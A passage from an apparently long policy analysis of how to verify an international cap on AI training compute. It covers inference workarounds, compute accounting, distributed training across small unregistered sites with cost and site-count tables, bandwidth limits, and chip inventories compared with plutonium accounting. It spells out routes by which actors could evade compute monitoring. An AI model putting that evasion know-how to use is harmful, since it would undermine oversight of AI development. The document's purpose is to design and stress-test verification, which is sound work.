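A cumulative limit would resolve this ambiguity by counting all training since the agreement took effect that contributed to a model's current weights. Each of the twelve separate products would then count as 9 × 10²² FLOP, and the monthly series as 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would need a record of the weights at the start and end of each run, perhaps a digital fingerprint that does not reveal the weights.

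The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model would be a poor way to limit total training compute, which it was never meant to do. Such a company takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Ten companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original compute. Together they would add three times the original amount, but none of them would exceed the threshold.

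### More inference in place of training

A developer can also get better results from a model without changing it, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times and submit the best answer. A monitor would see inference, and in this case the chips really would be doing nothing else. The operator could correctly say that it had trained nothing, and its rival could correctly say that the country now had an ability the training cap was supposed to prevent. No definition of training would resolve this disagreement.

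A central objection to training thresholds in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is that they leave out the compute used at inference. The EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the emerging British code all omit it. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. That hundredfold reduction is hypothetical, but even a much smaller one would matter under a strict cap. Ansari also lists three other workarounds that earlier researchers identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model.

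Ansari nevertheless accepts that thresholds are useful as a first screen. The size of a training run can identify models that deserve closer examination before anyone uses them. Extra inference also requires a trained model, and the operator has to pay for that inference again with every new problem. A training cap can therefore make dangerous capabilities more expensive, even if it can't rule them out.

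That defense works better for a regulator than for a treaty whose cap is the main limit. If a screen is used only to select models for testing, models below it go untested. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by providing for evaluations of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The evaluation rule would also have to specify how much inference the testers may use, because a model that fails a task in one attempt may succeed in one of a thousand, and each government could cite the result that suited it.

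Negotiators could lower the training cap to compensate, but a violation would then require less computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as this amount falls, finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable before the other parts of enforcement do. Limiting inference directly is also difficult. Ansari assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

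### AI agents that do AI research

Agents are models that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and running code. If agents do AI research, a monitor would see inference and perhaps some small training experiments, much as it would at any software company. The inference can still help a country get around a training cap if it leads to more efficient training methods.

The MIRI draft's research ban would cover some of this work, whatever chips it ran on. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Suppose a company asks its agents to make a drug-discovery model cheaper to train, and they find a method that also works for general models. A rival could call the result a prohibited advance even if the company described the project as medical research. A workable rule would apply the restrictions equally to people and agents, and would require the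 company to stop work and report such a discovery as soon as it recognized one.

It is also unclear how to count the agents' experiments. The draft treats a large-scale search for better training settings as a training run if it updates weights, but it doesn't specify how to tell whether a hundred small experiments are one search or a hundred separate runs. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out exploratory research if it improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That exemption no longer clearly covers the work when an agent learns the lesson and applies it to the next model.

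Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In 2025 they judged that current models did not obviously pose this problem, but warned that monitoring would become harder as capabilities improved. Agents have become far more capable since then. Inspectors could ask for the agents' instructions and the code the agents wrote, which would reveal much more about a project's purpose than any power reading. But those records would also contain trade secrets and customer data, so a company's refusal to hand them over would be ambiguous too.

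## Training hidden among cloud customers or spread across sites

An inspector with full access to one building may still see only part of a training run. In a shared cloud data center, many customers use the same chips, and most of their work is confidential. In a distributed run, the chips are spread across several sites, perhaps in different countries. In both cases, each observer's evidence can look ordinary, and a violation would be visible only if someone combined the evidence.

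### What the tenant, the host and the inspector see

Cloud companies own data centers and rent out the chips by the hour. The customer, or tenant, loads its own software and data onto the machines. The cloud company, or host, keeps them running and sends a bill.

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Its own code, data and results | Other tenants' work |
| Host | Who pays, how many chips each tenant has and for how long, power use, volume of network traffic | What a tenant's code does, what the tenant rents elsewhere |
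| Outside inspector | The chips, the meters and the records that the host hands over | Tenants' code and data, anything at undeclared sites |

Hosts control the machines and could often look further, but contracts and privacy laws restrict them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the records a verifier needs may include people's medical data or a state's classified intelligence, and that even storing them creates a risk of leaks. Some AI companies let customers choose to have no data kept. A foreign inspector who demanded to read everything would be asking the host to break its promises to every innocent customer, so a refusal would be about as likely whether or not anyone was cheating.

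As compromises, Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request, hosts could store a small random sample for a few days, and customers with little data could be exempt. The exemption is safe only if someone checks that those customers really do have little data. Storing the data would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of processing it, so cost is not the obstacle.

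A training run split among several hosts is harder to recognize. A run at the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 560,000 H100-hours with the chips at half their peak speed, and would cost about $1.1 million at $2 an hour. If five hosts each supplied a fifth of it over a month, each would see a customer renting about 156 chips for about $225,000. Universities and startups place orders of that size, and a company may use several hosts simply because no single host has enough free chips.

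One remedy is to add up each customer's orders across all hosts. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and nobody yet uses them to enforce export controls. Competing hosts would have to show their customer lists to a common auditor, who would also have to work out which customers share an owner.

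Even a perfectly accurate total of the chip-hours a customer rented could rule out a violation more easily than it could prove one. A company that rented 100,000 H100-hours could not have reached the Strict Threshold, even with the chips running at full capacity. A company that rented two million hours could have, but it could also have used those hours to run a busy chatbot service.

### Compute accounting

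Compute accounting lets a verifier check a whole data center without reading everything in it. The process has four steps:

1. The verifier counts the chip-hours used, for example with an electricity meter on each server. Cameras and tamper-evident seals help show that nobody has bypassed the meters.
2. The operator and its tenants declare their models, data and code, from which the verifier can calculate how many operations each job needed.
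3. The verifier re-runs a random sample of the declared work to check that it produces the declared results.
4. The verifier converts the confirmed operations into chip-hours and subtracts them from the total, which leaves the unexplained remainder.

For the conversion, Baker and colleagues give a formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (rated operations per chip-hour × utilization)

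Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a job achieves.

The verifier re-runs part of a training job using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save during training. It picks two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the earlier one leads to the later one. For inference, it re-runs a sample of the prompts. Many non-AI programs, such as physics simulations, can also be checked this way.

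The more of the declared segments are false, the fewer the verifier has to re-run to find one. If 5 percent are false and re-running always exposes a false segment, checking 59 random segments would catch at least one with 95 percent probability, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.95. If only 0.5 percent were false, the verifier would need to check about 600 for the same probability.

An honest operator can fail the check too. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so the same job can give slightly different answers on different runs. Baker and colleagues think developers can make inference exactly repeatable with little overhead. Training is harder to repeat exactly, although in some experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. If one in 1,000 segments of honest training failed, a check of 59 segments would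 wrongly flag about 6 percent of honest operators.

The verifier also needs a place to do the re-running that both governments trust not to leak the developer's code or the customers' data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be very difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes a scheme that needs a mutually verified data center and special hardware in ordinary data centers. A more skeptical essay, *can governments quickly and cheaply slow ai training*, argues that monitoring would barely slow training without highly accurate re-running and two other strong measures.

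Re-running can expose a false entry in the register, but it can't test hours for which nobody declared anything.

### A site with 5 percent of its hours unexplained

Suppose a cloud data center has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. The verifier confirms declared work that accounts for 6.84 million of them, leaving 360,000, or 5 percent, unexplained. That is equivalent to 500 chips running all month. At half their peak speed, 500 chips would reach the draft's post-training limit in five days and the Strict Threshold in about 47. They would need 13 years to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the same gap would hardly matter under that cap.

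The gap may exist only because the verifier assumed 50 percent utilization. If the chips actually averaged 47.5 percent, the declared work filled every hour of the month. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the verifier assumed 47.5 percent and the chips averaged 50 percent, someone could have used 5 percent of the hours for undeclared training without leaving a gap. Baker and colleagues report utilization from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the job and the hardware, so an error of 2.5 percentage points would not be surprising.

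An open project shows how large the error could be. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an effort to train a model with 535 billion weights over about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports a plan to do about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 11 racks of 72 Nvidia chips, which works out to roughly 20 percent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed. A verifier that assumed the chips ran at 50 percent of that speed would find about 60 percent of the project's chip-hours unexplained, even though its developers publish their code, data and training curves as they go.

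Hardware failures could also account for the gap. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Meta's record of 419 failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the 10,000-chip site would have about 140 failures a month. These would explain the whole 5 percent if each one held up a 1,000-chip job for two and a half hours while the chips stayed powered on, but less than a tenth of it if each one held up a single eight-chip server for a day.

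The verifier could test these explanations by checking which chips have missing hours and when. Failures should match repair records and affect different machines at different times. Five hundred neighboring chips with no declared work all month would be much more suspicious than a few lost minutes on every chip. In a shared building, the missing hours might all come from one known tenant, such as a hospital group that won't let anyone re-run its work. The verifier would then know who used the chips and for how long, but not what for.

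Invented figures can illustrate how much good records would help. If 40 percent of honest sites and 80 percent of cheating ones had gaps this large, a gap would be twice as likely at a cheating site, and finding one would raise a trusting government's suspicion from 5 percent to only about 10 percent. If records left only 2 percent of honest sites with an unexplained gap, and cheats could not produce matching records, an unexplained gap would be 40 times as likely at a cheating site and would raise suspicion from 5 percent to about 68 percent.

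Baker and colleagues would first ask the operator for clarification, then concentrate checks on the suspicious part of the site. They would have the operator switch off chips during an investigation only in extreme cases. Their system is meant to oversee thousands of chips working for months, and they warn that sampling methods may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would require more precision than they expect compute accounting to provide.

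### Training across distant sites

Chips in one building combine their results after every training step, usually over connections of at least 400 gigabits a second. A developer with fast private fiber between sites can train in much the same way. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 chips in two data centers roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept over 96 percent of the speed it got in one building.

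Sites connected over the ordinary internet have to exchange data much less often. Each site keeps a copy of the model and trains it for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then send each other the changes to their weights, average those changes and continue training from the result. The best-known family of methods, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), can in theory work with less than 100 megabits a second.

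The main drawback is that the copies diverge between exchanges, and their average is worse than a single model trained on all the data. Rahman estimates that waiting longer between exchanges wastes about 2 to 10 percent of the computation, and compressing the data exchanged wastes about 1 percent. Averaging many copies usually wastes the most, leaving between 15 and 90 percent of the computation useful in the runs he modeled. Small sites also have too little memory for a large model, so the developer may have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

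The largest DiLoCo-type run that Rahman found as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion weights trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the Strict Threshold and 48 times the level at which the MIRI draft would require approval. Runs over fast private links have probably been much larger, but companies publish less about them. Lockwood records in *multicluster training* that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites.

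A fast link between two data centers is weak evidence of anything illegal. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, 2026) reports that companies are spreading their largest clusters over several sites because one site can't supply enough power and cooling. WhiteFibre sells customers the use of two data centers 83 kilometers apart as a single cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a developer could feasibly run one 10-gigawatt training job across 23 sites.

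### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

In declared data centers, the parties could limit interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which data can pass between groups of chips. The limit would be set to allow inference but make large training runs impractically slow, since copies of a model need to exchange data with each other during training but not when answering users.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested limits on traffic between servers, using four A100 GPUs in two servers. Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes a second, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second. DiLoCo, a training method that synchronizes less often, reduced the total traffic of a training run from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes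 a second still exceeded the limit.

Innocent work sometimes came close to the limit or broke it. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and loading a model onto the servers briefly exceeded the limit. An agreement could make an exception for loading, which sends data in only one direction. Reinforcement learning is harder to handle because it consists largely of inference, and the two researchers left it for future work. Their monitor ran as software on the operator's own machines, so a real verifier would need something more secure. A test on four chips is also weak evidence about the traffic in a commercial data center.

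The bandwidth limit does not prevent training inside a group. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and slow links to everything else. If these were H100s running at half speed, one group could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in six months, but would need 50 years to reach 10²⁶. Bandwidth limits therefore suit an agreement with a high cap much better than one with a low cap, like the MIRI draft, unless the groups are very small.

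### Clusters too small to register

Compute accounting and bandwidth limits apply only to sites the verifier knows about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying known data centers, leaves hidden ones out of scope and suggests that solutions to that problem are more political than technical.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires owners to register every "covered chip cluster", originally defined as a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they share a location, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner networks them to work together. A secret network of smaller clusters was therefore illegal even under the original definition. But if inspectors found one part of the network, the owner could deny that the rest existed.

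Rahman simulated such a network to estimate what it could achieve. He assumed that each site had at most 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and that the run could last about two years. The table gives his estimates under the original definition. The third column shows how much computation a single well-designed cluster would need to train an equally good model.

| Limit exceeded | Size of limit (FLOP) | Equivalent computation in one place (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost |
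|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 34 | $31 million |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, the network would cost about three times as much as a single cluster. The estimates become less reliable as the runs get larger. Rahman fitted the model to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. He also assumed the developer had enough good data and was willing to risk discovery for up to two years. He is confident distributed runs could cross the existing thresholds, but much less confident about the exact figures above 10²⁶.

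In response, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) changed the definition to cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of this memory. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them could stay under the computing limit and still hold a large model. Rahman estimates that the change cuts the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion.

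In its April announcement, MIRI said that the new definition would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. In his full paper, published in May, Rahman also estimates about five times as many sites, but he puts the extra cost at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. That would change the table's 10²⁵ row to about 170 sites and $46 million. The cheapest arrangements he found for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already comply with the memory limit, so the new definition seems not to affect those two rows.

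The new rule also covers some innocent owners for the first time. A university with 40 A100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, has the computing power of about 13 H100s but 3,200 gigabytes of memory in total. It did not have to register under the old definition but would under the new one. Some of the unregistered clusters that inspectors found in the first year or two would probably belong to people who had misread the rules.

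### What one small site would prove

Suppose inspectors find an unregistered room with 16 H100s, busy day and night. They can count the chips and measure the memory, and both are within the limits. They might be able to tell from power readings whether the chips are training. But small training runs are legal, and the owner never had to declare any work, so the inspectors have no register to compare with what they see.

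Monitoring a site's internet connection would reveal little. Rahman calculates that a site in a large distributed training run could need less than 40 megabits a second, below the average upload speed of an American home, and nearly all internet traffic is encrypted.

Finding the room would also do little to establish that a network exists. If a country had 10,000 legal clusters of this size (an invented figure) and one secret network of 34, a cluster chosen at random would have a 0.3 percent chance of belonging to the network. If half of the legal clusters were training at any given time, learning that the chosen cluster was training would raise the chance to only 0.7 percent.

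The inspectors would learn far more from the files on the machines, which might include the addresses of other sites or weight changes that arrived from elsewhere. Proof that the room's machines worked together with those at even one other site of the same size would establish a breach, because the two sites would form an unregistered covered cluster. The accuser would not have to show how large the training run was. The inspectors might also be able to bring a lesser charge. At half speed, 16 H100s reach the MIRI draft's approval threshold in about two weeks, so if the logs showed a single run lasting a month, the owner would have broken the rules even if no other site was involved. Both charges depend on access to files that the owner may say are confidential.

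### Whether a secret network would be exposed

MIRI argues that a large network could not stay secret. Governments would locate nearly all existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few for anyone to hide. Technicians would have to install and repair machines at every site, and any of them might report the project. An inspection of one site might also lead inspectors to the others. Rahman adds that the purchases would attract attention, since a network able to train a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, a large Meta model, would need about $441 million of hardware.

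His ratings are more cautious when a government runs the network:

| Measure | Effectiveness against private groups | Effectiveness against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

A state can choose loyal staff, punish informers and pay from a secret budget. It may also hold chips that were already unaccounted for when the registry began. Rahman's top-rated measure relies on location checks that chips on the market today don't have. Owners can't add these checks to many existing chip models, so the gap would last as long as those chips do. Inspectors need an address to carry out a challenge inspection, and the accused government might be able to block it under the draft's consensus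 rule.

The number of sites matters even more. MIRI assumes tens of thousands of them in its announcement, but Rahman's simulation has fewer than 5,000 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and only two for a run of 10²⁴. Suppose each worker independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project (another invented figure). The project would stay secret about 5 percent of the time with 300 workers, but about 90 percent of the time with ten. A $1.6 million hardware purchase would not stand out either. The case for expecting exposure is therefore strong for a network at the frontier of AI, but weak for one that barely exceeds the cap in MIRI's draft.

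## Chips that cannot be accounted for

An inspector needs a reason to look for a hidden cluster, and one possible reason is that a country's records show more chips than anyone can find. Nuclear inspectors have compared records with stocks of nuclear material for more than half a century, and their experience suggests that such a gap proves very little on its own.

### Weighing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Plants that handle plutonium periodically measure how much they have and compare it with their books. The difference is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

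MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF is almost never zero, because measurements are imperfect and some material is lost. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel handles the plutonium dissolved in hot acid, behind thick shielding. Some of it coats the pipes, clogs the filters or leaves with the waste. MUF is sometimes negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

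The IAEA measures losses against the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, or 8 kilograms for plutonium. Whether inspectors can detect a loss that small depends on the typical size of the measurement error, given by σ, the standard deviation of the material unaccounted for (MUF).

Suppose the inspectors accept a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. They must then set the alarm at 1.645σ, because random errors exceed that level 5 percent of the time. For a 95 percent detection rate, the real loss has to be another 1.645σ above the alarm level, so that an error in the opposite direction hides it only 5 percent of the time:

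smallest loss caught 95% of the time = 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about what Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate, and can measure its annual balance to 1 percent of that amount, then σ is 80 kg and the alarm goes off at about 132 kg. A loss has to reach 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. If someone took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be 6.1 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody took anything. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.2, so an alarm would raise a trusting government's suspicion from 5 percent to 6 percent.

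Balancing the accounts every month makes sudden losses easier to detect. A month's throughput is about 667 kg, so σ falls to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to 22 kg. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a plant that has diverted nothing has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A badly calibrated instrument also makes the same error every month, so the errors add up instead of canceling.

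### Missing plutonium that turned up

Some alarming gaps have had innocent explanations. By 1994, a plant that made plutonium fuel at Tokai-mura in Japan had accumulated about 70 kg of unaccounted-for plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities. The operator said the powder had stuck to the inside of its equipment. To show this, it had to dismantle and clean the equipment, and the unexplained amount did not fall below 10 kg until late 1996.

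The British reprocessing plant THORP, at Sellafield, had a larger gap in its nuclear material accounts. In April 2005, after the gap appeared, staff sent a camera into a sealed concrete cell and found a broken pipe. About 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel, containing roughly 160 kg of plutonium, had collected on the floor. The pipe had probably been leaking since the previous summer. The accounts had correctly shown a loss, but staff could not tell from them whether the material had leaked or been stolen.

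Searching doesn't always explain a gap. After an American plant could not account for more than 40 kg of nuclear material in 1969, workers flushed and inspected every vessel, sump and catch basin, and recovered less than a tenth of it. Sometimes nobody searches, because the gap is within the expected error. In 2005, British officials dismissed a gap of 29.6 kg at Sellafield as an auditing matter, although it was almost four significant quantities.

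Because plutonium accounts are this imprecise, inspectors also put seals and cameras on the places where it could leave. A large amount of unaccounted-for material is much less worrying if every seal is intact.

### Counting chips

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so a chip registry has no weighing error. If an owner lists 10,000 chips, the inspector can ask to see all of them. The formula for material unaccounted for (MUF) still works with counts in place of weights, but every term in it can contain errors.

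| Line in the books | Where a gap could come from |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | Chips that owners bought or smuggled in before the agreement and never declared |
| Receipts | Domestic production that the factory under-reports, unrecorded imports |
| Shipments | Resale through brokers who keep poor records |
| Scrap | Chips that an owner lists as destroyed but still has, or destroyed without recording it |
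| Closing stock | Spares in a storeroom, chips away for repair, machines in transit |

The scrap entry needs the most care. In nuclear accounting, an operator must measure its waste independently. If it calculates the waste as whatever amount balances the books, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is always zero, even when material is missing. A data center that writes off every chip it can't find as scrap has the same problem. Inspectors would have to see chips destroyed, or at least collect the remains and check the serial numbers.

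The opening stock matters most, because every later balance starts from it. A chip that nobody declared at the start never produces a gap in the owner's books. It can appear only as a difference between the national total and an outside estimate of what the country should have. The IAEA had a related problem with North Korea in 1992, when the country's first declaration did not match the evidence. Inspectors asked for access to more sites, North Korea refused, and the dispute shifted from the figures to access.

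### How many chips there are

The best public estimates of how many AI chips exist come from Epoch AI, a research group that works mainly from chip companies' revenues, prices and disclosures. It estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. The other 4 million were mostly waiting for installation or power, so a registry that counted only running chips would miss them.

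*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large data centers, some still under construction in July 2026, represent about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. That implies a newer world total of about 44 million. This figure is probably too high for July, since some of those sites did not have their chips yet. But the world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the total should pass 44 million around the end of 2026.

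Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip numbers are good enough for studying the industry but much too rough for catching cheating. *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent ranges that mostly span a factor of about two. It doesn't subtract retired chips, and it leaves out smaller manufacturers. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. The uncertainty is large even for leading American developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

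Concentrated ownership would make a first inventory easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Auditing those five companies would cover most of it, but the other 29 percent of the 2025 stock amounts to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, spread over many owners.

China's share is smaller and less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives China 15 percent and the United States 75 percent of the computing power in a dataset of 500 large machines. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. Governments may know more. ChinaTalk's *How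 Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that Washington secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

Domestic production adds to the uncertainty. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute piece, cites an estimate that Huawei will make chips equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. A B300 does more than twice as many operations a second as an H100, so the range spans about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Counting the silicon coming out of the factories would not establish how many finished chips there are, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many can be completed.

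Legal imports should be much easier to track, since they come with export licenses. In January 2026 the United States began allowing case-by-case sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

### How many were smuggled

American export controls have barred the most powerful chips from China since 2022, but smugglers have brought in many anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also implies that China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic production, which would bring its total to about 1.9 million. Given the uncertainty about smuggling alone, the total could be anywhere from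 1.5 to 2.8 million.

The range is wide because most of the evidence concerns smugglers who got caught. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling comes to light, with a middle estimate of 25 percent. If all the allegations were true, the total smuggled would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 3 million at 10 percent. The published range is narrower because Epoch AI discounts some allegations and combines the result with a separate estimate of the Chinese resale market, calculated by multiplying the number of vendors by the volume each one sells. The median estimate is 530,000 from the diversion evidence and 700,000 from the resale evidence.

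Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 Chinese online listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called those data patchy and likely unreliable. Its full estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale model.

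One of the alleged cases closely resembles a standard calculation of material unaccounted for (MUF). Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, might have gone to China, but might also have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that the catalogue left out. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. A statistical test would not help, because the gap is far too large to be a counting error and the count doesn't show where the chips went.

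Trade records can show gaps too. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nuclear inspectors look for the same kind of mismatch between senders' and receivers' reports. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because selling these chips is legal in China and the buyer has little reason to deceive Chinese customs. But customs figures also disagree for ordinary reasons, for example when one office records the country that made the goods and the other records the last port.

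Public records probably miss many diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understated the total.

This history means that the first inventory would show a gap even if the Chinese government intended to comply fully. Companies with smuggled chips have their own reasons to keep them off the register, such as protecting a supplier or avoiding seizure. The gap would be about as likely whether or not the government was cheating, so it would be little evidence either way. An amnesty for chips declared in the first few months would make later gaps more informative, because honest owners would have much less reason to hide chips. The US government would have to accept that some of the declared chips had arrived in breach of US law. Whether a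 government is legally responsible for its smugglers' actions is a separate question.

### How many missing chips would matter

The chip equivalent of a significant quantity is the number of chips needed for one forbidden run:

chips needed = size of run ÷ (operations per second × utilization × seconds available)

At 40 percent utilization, an H100 does about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8,000 for a year. A run at the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 for 100 days, or 80 for a year. The largest run for which Epoch AI had a public estimate in mid-2026, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy about 146,000 H100s for 100 days.

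The table shows how small the 100-day quantities are next to the stocks.

| Stock | H100-equivalents | Share needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | Share needed for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, implied by July 2026 data | 44 million | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 150,000 |
| World, end of 2025 | 20 million | 1 in 680 | 1 in 68,000 |
| China, end of 2025 | 1.9 million | 1 in 65 | 1 in 6,500 |
| Smuggled into China by end of 2025 | 660,000 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 2,300 |

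For comparison, 8 kg is one-thousandth of the 8,000 kg that the plutonium plant processes each year. A Chinese chip registry could therefore be less precise than plutonium accounts would have to be if it enforced a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would have to be more precise to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Outside estimates fall far short of both standards. Epoch AI's correction of a million H100-equivalents equaled 34 of the larger quantities. Suppose China registered 1.7 million H100-equivalents and the United States expected 1.9 million. The missing 200,000 could do nearly seven runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, but the declaration would be well inside the range of 1.5 to 2.8 million. Accusing China on that basis would be like accusing a plutonium plant over a MUF smaller than its measurement error.

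Checking chips that are already on a register is far easier. If 29,000 of 1.9 million registered chips were missing, with each chip equivalent to one H100, inspectors who asked to see about 195 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 290 were missing, they would have to check about 19,500 for the same chance.

That calculation assumes that honest owners can produce every chip. Suppose instead that 0.5 percent of registered chips are missing at any time for innocent reasons, such as repairs and typing errors. (This figure and the next are invented.) The inspectors could then check 600 chips and raise the alarm if seven or more were missing. They would flag an honest country about 3 percent of the time, and one that had also diverted 29,000 chips about 96 percent of the time. But if 2 percent of chips were missing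 for innocent reasons, the same test would flag an honest country about 95 percent of the time.

The uncertainty therefore lies in record-keeping rather than in weighing. That is an improvement, because record-keeping can get better. A few years of routine inspections would show how many chips honest owners lose, and repair shops could keep records that inspectors can check. Devices that report a chip's location would also help, if inspectors could trust them. None of this applies to chips that were never registered, or to registered chips that are present but doing forbidden work.

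### Where chips differ from plutonium

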